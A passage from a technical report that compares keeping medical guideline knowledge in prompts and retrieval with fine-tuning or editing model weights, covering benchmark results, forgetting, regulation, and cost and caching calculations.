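The added line about the drug matters because deleting a passage removes it only from the context. If the model also learned the 2024 advice in its original training, deleting the table row leaves that advice uncontradicted.

An edit to a prompt or retrieved note takes effect with the next question. *KARLA* (2026) illustrates the difference in speed with an artificial test that gives each chosen entity all the facts of another entity of the same type. A model that reads from an external knowledge base only needed the base swapped. Models without one needed hundreds of LoRA training steps to learn the revised facts, though larger models learned faster.

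### The revision as weights

1. Write new training examples for each change, in varied wording and with patient cases.
2. Add examples of what stays the same, such as the breast cancer advice.
3. Train the model and keep a copy of the previous weights.
4. Check that the old advice is gone, using questions that differ from the training examples.
5. Check for lost abilities.

The wording of the examples used to teach one fact also affects the model's recall of other facts. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats, the final model answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46% correctly.

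In one experiment, a model was taught one fact and then ten more, using either varied examples or repeated statements at each stage. It answered about 46% of questions about the original fact when the later facts were taught with varied examples, and about 8% when they were taught with repeated statements. How the original fact was taught made no clear difference. A careless update could therefore undo an earlier careful one. It is probably safer to go back to the original model each time and train it on the full current set of examples, though this means repeating the work.

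A model can also still give the old answer after being fine-tuned on the new one. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after one LoRA update, Qwen3-4B gave the outdated answer to 9.8% of reworded questions on one benchmark. The paper's method reduced this to 1.3%. A hospital that tested only the wording it had trained on could miss such cases.

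Adding, replacing and deleting a fact make different demands:

| Change | In text | In weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Insert a passage | Train on varied examples of the new fact |
| Replace | Insert the new passage and remove every old copy | Train on the new answer, then check that the old one no longer appears |
| Delete | Remove every copy, and state the withdrawal if the model may know the old fact | Write examples whose correct answer leaves the old fact out |

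Deleting a fact through training is awkward because training requires a desired output and deletion doesn't specify one, so somebody has to decide what the model should write instead.

### How much outdated medicine do models remember?

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, looked for outdated medical advice in models' weights using systematic reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, which updates many of its reviews as evidence changes. They had GPT-4o mini turn each of 16,501 reviews into a question with one of three answers: supported, refuted or not enough information. Of these questions, 1,535 came from reviews with more than one edition, and the answer had changed for 512 of them. Two annotators checked all 512. For example, the 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics help prevent repeated urinary infections in children, while the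 2019 review found that they may help a little.

Eight models answered the 512 questions without any documents, and 32.0% to 40.6% of their answers matched the outdated verdict. For comparison, a model guessing among three options would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Six of the eight agreed slightly better with the old answers than with the new, while Llama 3.3 agreed clearly better with the new.

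Better evidence comes from the full set of questions, where the models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The titles of older reviews also appear more often in the published training data of one model, OLMo 2. Old findings have had longer to spread across the web, so a model may learn them more firmly.

Vladika and colleagues also tried simple retrieval with five of the models, searching PubMed for each question and adding the abstract of the first result to the prompt. F1, averaged over the three possible answers, rose by 3.2 to 16.2 points but reached only 35.4 to 42.2 out of 100. The first result may not be the current review or even answer the question, so the test shows more about the limits of a careless search than about how much correct text can help.

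### How well do models apply a revision they can read?

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, studied the problem without the search step. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes to recommendations from 308 guideline updates. GPT-5 extracted the changes and checked them in a separate step. The changes include 541 additions, 75 removals and 73 replacements, and most of the others alter a dose, a threshold, a test, a procedure, a patient group or the strength of a recommendation.

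In the main test, the prompt contained the old recommendation and supporting passages from the new guideline, and the model had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 judged whether each answer recognised the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every clinically important part of the change. The figures are percentages of answers:

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully applied |
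|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3 | 82.4 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 89.8 | 78.0 | 58.2 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 91.9 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 55.1 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 88.9 | 81.9 | 53.8 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
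| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2 | 89.2 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.1 | 91.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

Every model recognised far more changes than it fully applied. The gap was 32.3 points for Qwen3-4B and still 20.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model. Larger versions of the same model usually did better on all three measures, but the gap did not shrink significantly.

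Two physicians checked 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers. The sample included extra cases of some kinds of change, including replacements. They judged that 277 answers recognised the change and 156 fully applied it. Of the other 144, 61 were clinically wrong, and 83 left something out but were still consistent with the new guideline.

Few failures came from repeating old advice. Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in only 5.9% of its answers. More often it dropped a condition, got the strength of a recommendation wrong or named the wrong patients. Outdated content was most common when the new guideline adjusted an existing recommendation, appearing in 10.7% of answers about a change in strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% for additions. Qwen3-4B fully applied 72.0% of removals but only 41.1% of replacements, although it recognised 94.5% of replacements. Long new recommendations were also harder to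 apply in full.

An instruction to put the new evidence first reduced outdated advice but barely improved completeness. The share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share of changes that were fully applied rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%.

Replacing a text can therefore fail to change the answer. The search may miss the new passage or return an old copy. The model may follow what it learned in training, or only part of the new text. ChronoEvo tests what happens after the search, and it may exaggerate the difficulty for a hospital that stores finished recommendations. Its prompts never contained the new recommendation itself, and the supporting passages may not always have included every detail the grader expected. Copying "weak recommendation, only after platinum-based chemotherapy" from a stored line should be easier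 than working it out from excerpts. The results are a good reason to store each recommendation whole and keep the old one out of the prompt.

### Training on the contrast with wrong answers

Huang and colleagues wrote cancer questions from American guidelines. The questions contrast each current recommendation with the model's own wrong answer, which may never have appeared in any guideline. In the matching format, one item presents several similar patients with a shared list of answers, so the model has to tell closely related recommendations apart.

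They trained Qwen3-4B on each format and compared it with retrieval and with two editing methods, AlphaEdit and RECIPE. One test asked for the stage of a cancer in 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry. The other, HealthBench Professional, scores answers to clinicians' real questions, and here serves as a check for lost abilities:

| Qwen3-4B | Correct cancer stage | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|
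| Unmodified | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Trained on matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Trained on short-answer questions | 62.7% | 0.253 |
| Trained on multiple-select questions | 61.7% | 0.243 |
| Trained on fill-in questions | 61.5% | 0.237 |
| Simple RAG | 59.6% | 0.177 |
| RECIPE | 63.8% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit | 57.9% | 0.087 |

Matching questions gave the best result on both tests, and the formats ranked in much the same order on cancer staging with Llama 3.1 8B. Retrieval and editing both lowered the HealthBench score, but editing lowered it far more. A hospital can switch retrieval off for questions it doesn't suit, whereas edited weights affect every answer.

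Training also seems to have displaced some old knowledge. The model's score on the lung cancer part of an older test fell from 32.7% to 23.2% after training on matching questions. Only 43.8% of the questions in that part still agree with current guidelines. The model's accuracy on current lung cancer staging rose from 44.8% to 58.4%, so it had not simply become worse at lung cancer.

However, neither main test includes questions about the individual recommendations in the training set. The results show that training improved the model's knowledge of cancer in general, but not what share of the changes it learned or how often it gave the old answer.

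### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact and leave everything else alone. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, describe the leading approach, which treats certain matrices as a lookup table. Such a matrix *W* turns a key *k*, the activations at the last token of the subject's name, into a value *v* that helps produce the answer. An editing program first finds the matrices that matter for the fact. It then searches for the value that would make the model give the new answer, and solves for a change Δ to the matrix that makes this quantity as small as possible:

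$$\lambda_1\,\|(W+\Delta)K-V\|^2+\lambda_2\,\|(W+\Delta)K_0-V_0\|^2$$

*K* and *V* hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ those of existing knowledge. The first term measures how far the matrix is from giving the new answers, the second how much it disturbs the old ones, and the two λs set the balance. For a single fact the solution is

$$\Delta=\lambda_1\,r\,k^{\top}A^{-1},\qquad r=v-Wk,\qquad A=\lambda_1 kk^{\top}+\lambda_2K_0K_0^{\top}$$

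The edit changes the output for any other subject, with key *k′*, by $\lambda_1 k^{\top}A^{-1}k'$ times *r*. This factor tends to be large when the model represents the two subjects similarly. Kaplan and colleagues found much the same interference in fine-tuning.

The method suits facts such as the name of a president. It is poorly suited to clinical recommendations, which depend on the disease, the earlier treatment and the strength of the evidence. Also, when a recommendation is withdrawn, there is no new answer to replace the old one.

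Early studies reported a success rate of around 96% for single edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a rate of 38.5% when they edited answers that Llama 2 7B had got wrong and then asked it the questions in the ordinary way. Much of the difference came from how the earlier studies scored answers. Those studies fed the model the correct tokens as it wrote, so one mistake could not lead to another, and cut its answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid any later errors. After 1,000 sequential edits, average success was about 10%.

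Edits can also fail in a longer conversation. Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* that text before the question often makes an edited model give its original answer again. Clinical questions usually come with a patient's history, so tests of an edit should include one.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) edited models with 3 to 8 billion weights to correct their wrong answers to medical exam questions. Most methods corrected fewer than half of these answers. On one exam, AlphaEdit corrected 43.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers and 31.2% of its answers to new scenarios that used the same facts, but 13.3% of its previously correct answers to other questions became wrong. The 43.9% is less impressive than it seems, because switching at random to one of the other three options would correct a third of the wrong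 answers. Including a written explanation with the answer in each edit improved average performance by 6 to 11%.

### Repeated edits

Damage accumulates with successive edits. In the same medical study, Llama 3.1 8B's score on a school mathematics test fell from 77.9% to zero after 50 edits with an older method, MEMIT, and some of its output was random punctuation. With AlphaEdit, which protects existing knowledge better, the mathematics score fell only slightly after 100 edits. But accuracy on other medical questions fell by 9.5 points for Llama and by 28.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B.

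The guideline updates in ChronoEvo contain between five and six changes each on average, so 100 edits would cover only about 18 updates. Liu and colleagues found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit had failed after 2,000 edits made one after another, whereas 10,000 edits made together still worked. They attribute this to each sequential edit adding to the total change in the weights. The upper limit on the size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits if the method ignores earlier edits, and with the logarithm of that number if it protects them. The limit does not grow if the method solves for all the edits at once.

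They also derived a formula for adding one edit at a time that gives the same weights as solving for all the edits together, apart from rounding errors. A hospital could more simply keep a list of its edits and apply the whole list to the original weights whenever the list changes.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose another remedy in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They trace the loss of general abilities to a few dominant patterns in each matrix, and their method, tested on up to 20,000 edits, shields those patterns from the edits. However, in *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025), a simple baseline that supplies facts as context beat every weight-editing method tested, with up to 100 edits.

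### Related facts

Editing one fact in a model should also change the facts that depend on it. If a guideline drops a drug, for example, the model's list of treatments for the disease should change too. *SUIT* (2025) tested for such consequences after 100 single edits. AlphaEdit got 21% of the logical implications right, and the paper's own method got 26%. Both scored zero on one of two kinds of question that combine the edited fact with another. The edits also disturbed some facts that should have stayed the same. Both methods scored 100% on one measure of this, but on a second measure AlphaEdit scored 60% and the paper's own method 50%. A model can at least reason from a new fact in its context, though it often failed to do so in the tests of combined facts described earlier.

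Fine-tuning a model to change one fact can also make it get others wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking facts that share a person, place or thing. They used LoRA to teach four models false replacements, such as Lyon for the capital of France, and then tested the models on facts up to five links away that they had previously answered correctly. About 36% of the answers became wrong. The rate was 64% where two names were nearly identical, but such pairs were rare, so similar names explain little of the damage.

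Facts whose answer appears in many other facts were the most vulnerable, and changing one of them tended to do more damage elsewhere. In medicine, such an answer might be a common drug like cisplatin. The damage was smaller when the model was also trained to keep its original behaviour on a small set of these facts. The size of the effect may be different for real revisions, which replace an old fact with a true one that fits the rest of the model's knowledge.

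### Lost abilities

Catastrophic forgetting can affect skills as well as facts. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the originals and found that scores for general abilities were 33.2 points lower on average after fine-tuning. Three of the models were fine-tuned to estimate the nutrients in a described meal. The originals recognised 98.8% of messages that weren't about food, but the fine-tuned versions recognised 22.6%, and one of them answered "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate.

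Much of this loss may be avoidable. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that developers usually choose training settings based only on the new task. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B to use software tools, smaller training steps and smaller batches of examples lowered the score on the new task by 1 point but reduced the loss on earlier abilities by 9 points. A hospital can likewise include general tests when it chooses its settings. The new tasks in that study were science questions, tool use and bar exam questions, which mainly tested skills. New facts may be harder to add without harm, because Kaplan and colleagues found that they interfered with similar old ones.

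A model can also be repaired after fine-tuning. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) describes blending the weights of a clinical Llama model with those of a general one. The blend kept the clinical knowledge and followed instructions better. Tang and colleagues leave both models unchanged. The fine-tuned model answers first, and the original model reads that answer before writing its own. This method kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the lost general abilities, but every question needs both models.

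### A new base model

A hospital that changes its base model can keep its documents, but it has to test them again with the new model. Given the same passages in ChronoEvo, one model fully applied 50.7% of changes and another 77.9%. Notes that one model wrote from its own cases can also make a different model perform worse.

Replacing the base model means fine-tuning again, because a LoRA file works only with the model it was trained for. The training examples can sometimes be reused, but Huang and colleagues built theirs around one model's mistakes, and a new model will make different ones. Tang and colleagues' method can postpone this work by having a different model read the fine-tuned model's answers before giving its own. Gemini 3.5 Flash's average error in estimating nutrients fell from 17.44 to 14.08 when it first read the answers of a small fine-tuned Qwen model.

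### Deleting personal or withdrawn data

Sometimes an operator needs to remove information altogether, for example when a journal retracts a study or a patient's record should never have been in the system. European data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. If the information is stored as text, the operator deletes the document, its index entries and any stored copies. Experience notes are harder to clean up, because a model may have used one note to write the next.

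How to remove a record's influence from a model's weights depends on which training used the record. If it was only in the data for one LoRA file, the operator can remove its influence completely by discarding that file and training a new one without the record. If it was in the data for the base model, only the developer could remove it this way, by repeating the original training without it.

Asking a model questions is a poor test of whether a fact has been deleted, because a model that no longer gives the answer may still hold traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues studied facts that their model had learned from repeated statements and then lost, so that it failed every question about them. Learning had raised the log probability of the original statements, and a median of 69% of that increase remained. They had to know the statements already to measure this, so the result doesn't show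 that someone who didn't know them could extract them.

### When a changed model needs fresh review

Software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, so its maker may need a regulator's agreement before changing it. In the United States, most devices that need review go through a procedure called 510(k). The maker must file again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use. The rule depends on the change's effect, so replacing a document could require a new filing, as could retraining.

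Since 2022, US law has also let the Food and Drug Administration authorise a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and the risks. It can then make those changes without filing again, as long as it keeps to the plan. A yearly guideline update seems well suited to this, since the maker knows what kind of change to expect and can set the tests beforehand.

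The European Union's medical device regulation works in a similar way. Once an independent assessor, called a notified body, has approved a device's technical documents, the assessor must also approve any change that could affect the device's safety, its performance or the conditions for its use. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires high-risk systems to undergo a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A substantial modification is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects either the system's compliance with the act or its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes that the maker specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

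## What does each route cost?

Revising a guideline takes staff time whether a hospital supplies its guidelines to the model as text or fine-tunes the model on them. Supplying them as text makes every question slightly more expensive, whereas a fine-tuned model needs expensive retraining each time the guidelines change.

| | Knowledge as text | Knowledge as weights |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | Choosing and cleaning documents, building a search index | Writing and checking training examples, computation, testing |
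| Each question | Extra input tokens, search fees, a longer wait, memory | Hosting, or a higher price per token on some services |
| New knowledge | Editing, indexing, testing | New examples, more computation, tests for lost knowledge |
| New base model | Testing | Training again, then testing |

Automatic prompt rewriting also needs practice runs before the new prompt is ready to use, and GEPA needed thousands of them. Changing a medical product by either route may require regulatory review.

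Computing a search index costs almost nothing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed its larger embedding model at $0.13 per million tokens, so embedding the urology guideline, at about 100,000 tokens, would cost 1.3 cents. Having a language model condense the documents first takes longer, but a hospital does it only once per edition. For *RAD* (2025), a diagnosis system, collecting and condensing guideline text for every disease in a hospital dataset took about 31 minutes. That time grows with the number of diseases, not the number of patients.

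Fine-tuning usually takes longer than prompting. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) reports 413 minutes of fine-tuning for a model that produces extra clinical texts, while the paper's own prompting method needed no training. The two studies had different tasks, so the times are only a rough guide.

### The break-even point

Suppose a hospital makes *U* updates a year, and each one costs *C* more through training than through text. Training saves an amount *s* on each question, because the knowledge no longer takes up input tokens. Over a year with *N* questions the hospital saves *N* × *s* and spends an extra *U* × *C*. The two are equal when

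$$N = \frac{U \times C}{s}$$

Here is an example with invented numbers. Each question needs 4,000 tokens of knowledge, and input costs $1 per million tokens, so training saves $0.004 per question. The hospital updates its knowledge four times a year at an extra $5,000 each time, or $20,000 a year. Training breaks even at 20,000 / 0.004 = 5 million questions a year, or about one every six seconds on average.

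If the provider takes 90% off the price of text it has processed before, the saving falls to $0.0004 per question and the break-even point rises to 50 million questions.

The formula assumes that both systems answer equally well. If they don't, accuracy should usually matter more than price, because the $20,000 at stake is small next to the harm a few wrong treatment recommendations could do. The formula also leaves out the cost of the first round of training. A change of base model counts as one more update. If the hospital runs the tuned model on its own or rented machines, it has to add their yearly cost to the numerator, because it pays for them whether or not anyone uses the model.

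### Prompt caching

The discount in the example comes from prompt caching. When a model processes a prompt, it computes a key-value cache in which each token's entry depends on all the tokens before it. A provider can store this cache and reuse it for the next request, but only up to the first token where the new prompt differs from the old one.

A fixed document at the start of the prompt meets this condition every time. Retrieved passages rarely do, because they change with each question. Even if the same passage comes up twice, the model has to process it again when different text precedes it. The provider can reuse the standing instructions in front of the passages, but the passages usually cost full price.

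The table shows what this means for the urology guideline. The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, as listed in late November 2026, and include the increase that Google set for 1 December. The last three columns give the cost per question of the knowledge alone, in cents:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | 4,000 retrieved tokens | Whole guideline, cached | Whole guideline, uncached |
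|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 80 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $0.15 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 15 |

The discount on the strongest models is now well above 90%. With Claude Fable 5.2 it is 97.5%, so sending the entire guideline with every question costs less than sending a few retrieved pages. The hospital would also avoid the risk that a search misses the right passage, though a long context can lower accuracy in other ways.

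These prices apply only while the cache exists. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the text for five minutes, or 2 times for an hour. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price for 30 minutes, or 2.5 times for 12 hours. A ward that asks Claude Fable 5.2 one question every two hours would find the cache expired each time and pay at least $1.00 to store the guideline again, which is more than sending it without caching. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google charges $1 per million tokens per hour to store a cache that the customer sets up explicitly, so keeping the guideline cached all year would cost $876.

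Some models also charge a higher rate for long prompts. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 per million for longer ones, and cached tokens count towards the 100,000. The full guideline plus a question would probably go just over that limit.

A hospital that runs its own model has to hold the cache in its own memory instead. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 131 kilobytes of key-value cache per token, so the guideline takes up 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model's weights. Researchers have developed smaller stored states for documents, partly to reduce this memory use.

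### Which providers still sell fine-tuning?

The largest providers have moved away from fine-tuning their best models. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can't start training jobs from 6 January 2027. GPT-4.1, one of the models they can still train, shuts down eight days later, along with every fine-tuned version of it. OpenAI gave three months' notice of the shutdown, so a hospital that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its guideline would have that long to choose, train and test another model.

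Google Cloud still sells supervised fine-tuning, listing Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash at $10 per million training tokens and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $3. It lists no Gemini 4 model. It also fine-tunes open models from several developers, including the medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B at $1.14. Customers can choose between LoRA and full fine-tuning for open models. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says LoRA is cheaper and needs less data, while full fine-tuning can potentially produce higher quality.

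Other ways to fine-tune proprietary models are more limited. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models, announced in early 2026 that current customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. According to Tessl, a company that sells coding tools, Amazon still let businesses fine-tune Anthropic's Claude after OpenAI began to withdraw. Anyone with suitable hardware can train an open model without a provider's permission.

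A customer may also be able to buy a ready-made specialised model. OpenAI sells a legal configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price per token as the general version.

### The calculation with current prices

Gemini 3.5 Flash is convenient for calculating real costs because Google charges the same to use the original or a fine-tuned version, provided it may process the data anywhere in the world. (From January 2027, Gemini 3.8 Flash will have the same input and training prices as 3.5 Flash.) If the knowledge would take up 4,000 tokens of each prompt, fine-tuning saves 0.6 cents per question, or 0.06 cents if those tokens were already cached.

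The cost of an update depends on how much training text the hospital needs. Han and colleagues estimated that a 14-billion-weight model would need to train on about 100 times as much text as the original to match RAG. For a guideline of 100,000 tokens, that means 10 million tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash charges $9 per million output tokens, so writing them would cost $90, plus a few dollars for the passages it reads. One pass of training would cost another $100. The computation for an update would therefore cost about $200 if the same ratio holds for Gemini, which nobody has tested.

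No price list covers the clinicians who check the training examples and test the result. Suppose they need 40 hours more than they would for a text update, at $100 an hour. Each update then costs about $4,200, nearly all of it for people. With four updates a year, the break-even points are:

| Cost included | Knowledge at full price | Knowledge in a cache |
|---|---|---|
| Computation only | 130,000 questions a year | 1.3 million |
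| Computation and staff | 2.8 million | 28 million |

A hospital that asks 1,000 questions a day, or 365,000 a year, would recover the cost of the computation if it could not use caching, but not the cost of the staff.

Search fees slightly strengthen the case for training. Google charges $2.50 per 1,000 prompts that search a customer's own data, and OpenAI charges the same per 1,000 file searches. Avoiding this fee saves another quarter of a cent per question, which lowers the break-even point from 2.8 million questions to 2 million.

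Rules on where data may be processed can remove the saving from fine-tuning. If the hospital needs Gemini 3.5 Flash to run in a particular region, Google charges 1.5 times the regional base price for every token on a tuned version. Take a question with 1,000 tokens of patient history, 4,000 tokens of knowledge and a 500-token answer. The original model costs 1.32 cents with the knowledge at full price and 0.73 cents with it in a cache. The tuned model doesn't need the 4,000 tokens but still costs 0.99 cents, so it would never save money compared with caching, however many questions the hospital asked. OpenAI's September price list had the same 50% surcharge on tuned versions of GPT-4.1.

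The length of the answer can affect cost as much as the amount of knowledge in the prompt. In the Mayo Clinic study, the improved systems' answers were more than 400 words shorter than the unmodified model's. At Gemini 3.5 Flash's output price, that saves about half a cent per answer, almost as much as removing 4,000 tokens of uncached knowledge from the prompt. The system that used retrieval without fine-tuning also gave short answers, so a hospital can get this saving without training a model.

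### A small tuned model in place of a large general one

The sum looks very different if training lets a hospital replace an expensive model with a cheap one. The saving per question then includes the lower price of every other token. The next table uses the same question as before, at worldwide prices. It compares Claude Fable 5.2 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which costs $0.30 per million tokens of input and $2.50 per million tokens of output. The last two columns show how many questions a year a tuned Flash-Lite needs to recover its updates, at about $4,100 each, if it replaces the system in that row:

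| System | Cents per question, full price | Cents per question, cached | Break-even, full price | Break-even, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 with text | 6.0 | 2.9 | 280,000 | 610,000 |
| Flash-Lite with text | 0.28 | 0.17 | 14 million | 140 million |
| Tuned Flash-Lite | 0.16 | – | – | – |

Training pays for itself after a few hundred thousand questions, compared with using the large model. The number would be even lower compared with a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before its answer, because providers bill those tokens as output.

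But nearly all of the saving comes from using the smaller model, which a hospital can do without training by giving Flash-Lite the guideline as text. Training is worth paying for only if it makes the small model accurate enough when text alone does not. In the medical studies, text alone was enough for Mistral Small on the German guideline but not for the smallest models in radiology.

A small model may also need more attempts. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) compares a small model and a leading one on writing clinical notes, with a checking step that can send a draft back for refinement. The two models used almost the same number of tokens per call, and a refinement used about 1.9 times as many as a first draft. Refinements made up 53% of the small model's rounds and 22% of the large one's. That works out at about 2.1 rounds per note for the small model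 and 1.3 for the large one, so the small model used roughly twice as many tokens per finished note. At the prices above, the small model would still be far cheaper, but the extra rounds add to the wait.

### Measured costs and response times

Few studies measure the cost of both routes on the same task. Most compare one way of supplying text with another, or with supplying no text at all.

Fine-tuning is impractical for patient records because the facts differ for every patient and change with every visit. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) compares filling the context with a patient's recent records to retrieving the 50 documents closest in meaning to the question. Retrieval found at least as many of the relevant facts and processed 69% fewer tokens, about 330,000 fewer on average. At current prices, the tokens saved would cost 49 cents with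 Gemini 3.5 Flash and $2.64 with Claude Fable 5.2. Retrieval also kept the cost nearly constant, since the input stayed near 50,000 tokens however long the patient's record was.

The cheapest models gained the most accuracy from this method. The share of facts recalled rose by 0.18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 0.06 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.03 for GPT-5.4 Nano. Keyword search, which is simpler, raised Gemini's share by 0.07 but slightly lowered the other two. So how much a hospital saves on tokens depends partly on how much effort it puts into its search.

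Retrieval slows responses. In *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026), the recommended system scored 25.6% higher than the model alone, in relative terms, and took 32.4% longer to respond. Having the model draft a provisional answer to guide the search added 30.1% to the response time, while rewording the question added 3.6%. Sorting questions by type beforehand cut the average response time from 20.7 seconds to 14.3 and slightly improved the score, presumably because some questions could then skip the search.

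A difference of a few seconds hardly matters for a weekly tumour board, but it matters more to a doctor who asks a question with the patient in the room. Caching shortens the wait for a fixed document because the model doesn't have to process the text again. A fine-tuned model doesn't have to search for or process extra text at all.

A hospital that hosts an open model has to buy or rent enough memory to run it. *Optimizing Medical Question-Answering Systems* (2025) gives figures for two models, both long out of date, that the researchers fine-tuned and combined with retrieval. Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, took 3.8 seconds per answer and 18 gigabytes of graphics memory. Falcon, with 40 billion, took 5.2 seconds and 42 gigabytes. GPT-4, which the researchers used over the internet, was faster and more accurate than either.

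### Thomson Reuters and C3 AI

Two companies have explained why they went beyond prompts, retrieved notes and simple fine-tuning. Both sell AI products, so their accounts of their own models also serve as marketing.

Thomson Reuters publishes legal and tax information and sells CoCounsel, an AI system for lawyers. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that the company began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA training. The models improved at the tasks they were trained on and got worse at others. In a much larger effort, the company then took an open model from the Qwen family, continued its pretraining on 200 billion tokens of legal, regulatory, news and other text, and trained it in several further stages, some of them inside the company's own search and research tools. Continued pretraining did little in the small experiments on news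 events, but those used only a tiny fraction as much text.

The resulting model, called Thomson, went on sale in August 2026. According to company figures in LawNext's *Thomson Reuters launches Thomson, its own proprietary LLM* (2026), Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million over two years on people and computing, of which the final training run cost $450,000, or about 1%. Thomson Reuters' *Thomson technical report* describes a team of no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, using at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at any time. Lorica adds that the hardest things for other companies to copy include the more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and the tests that could detect when a model improved in law but declined elsewhere.

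Thomson Reuters says its approach made the model cheaper to run than general frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE. It would take heavy use for those savings alone to cover $20 million a year. Reading a 50,000-token contract with Claude Fable 5.2 costs 40 cents, so even if Thomson cost nothing to run, the company would need to review 50 million such contracts a year to recover its spending through savings on input costs. The company has other reasons for the project, such as control over its own model, which the technical report names as a goal.

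Joel Hron, who leads the company's AI work, told Lorica that Thomson handles 5 to 10% of the processing in CoCounsel, mainly the review of large sets of contracts. The break-even formula favours training for this kind of work because it involves many similar requests and long inputs. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, along with smaller ones, handle the rest of the processing.

Programmers at C3 AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, use a proprietary framework, the Type System, that doesn't appear in public training data. According to company figures relayed by Lorica, models with retrieval alone passed 11% of C3's internal coding tests. Giving leading models tools and letting them work as agents raised this to around 60%, but a response then took about two minutes. C3 trained its own model, Narwhal, for coding, documentation and customer support.

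Lorica concludes that the models had access to the information but hadn't really learned how the framework worked. This fits the low scores on CL-bench. But an 11% pass rate could equally come from a poor search, and C3 wrote the tests itself. The jump to 60% with no change to the weights shows that much of the problem lay in how the models used the text. One remaining drawback of the text route for C3 was the two-minute wait, which the break-even formula leaves out.

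Both companies have trained more than once. C3 has repeated its process over five generations of open models. Thomson Reuters (2026) says it has changed the model underneath Thomson many times and will keep doing so as better ones appear.

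## Can people see what knowledge an answer rests on?

A doctor asks whether sacituzumab govitecan is still an option for a patient with metastatic bladder cancer. The model answers that it no longer is, and cites the 2025 urology guideline. The doctor could ask four different things about what that answer rests on:

| Question | Knowledge as text | Knowledge as weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the knowledge supplied? | Yes | Only the training examples, if someone kept them |
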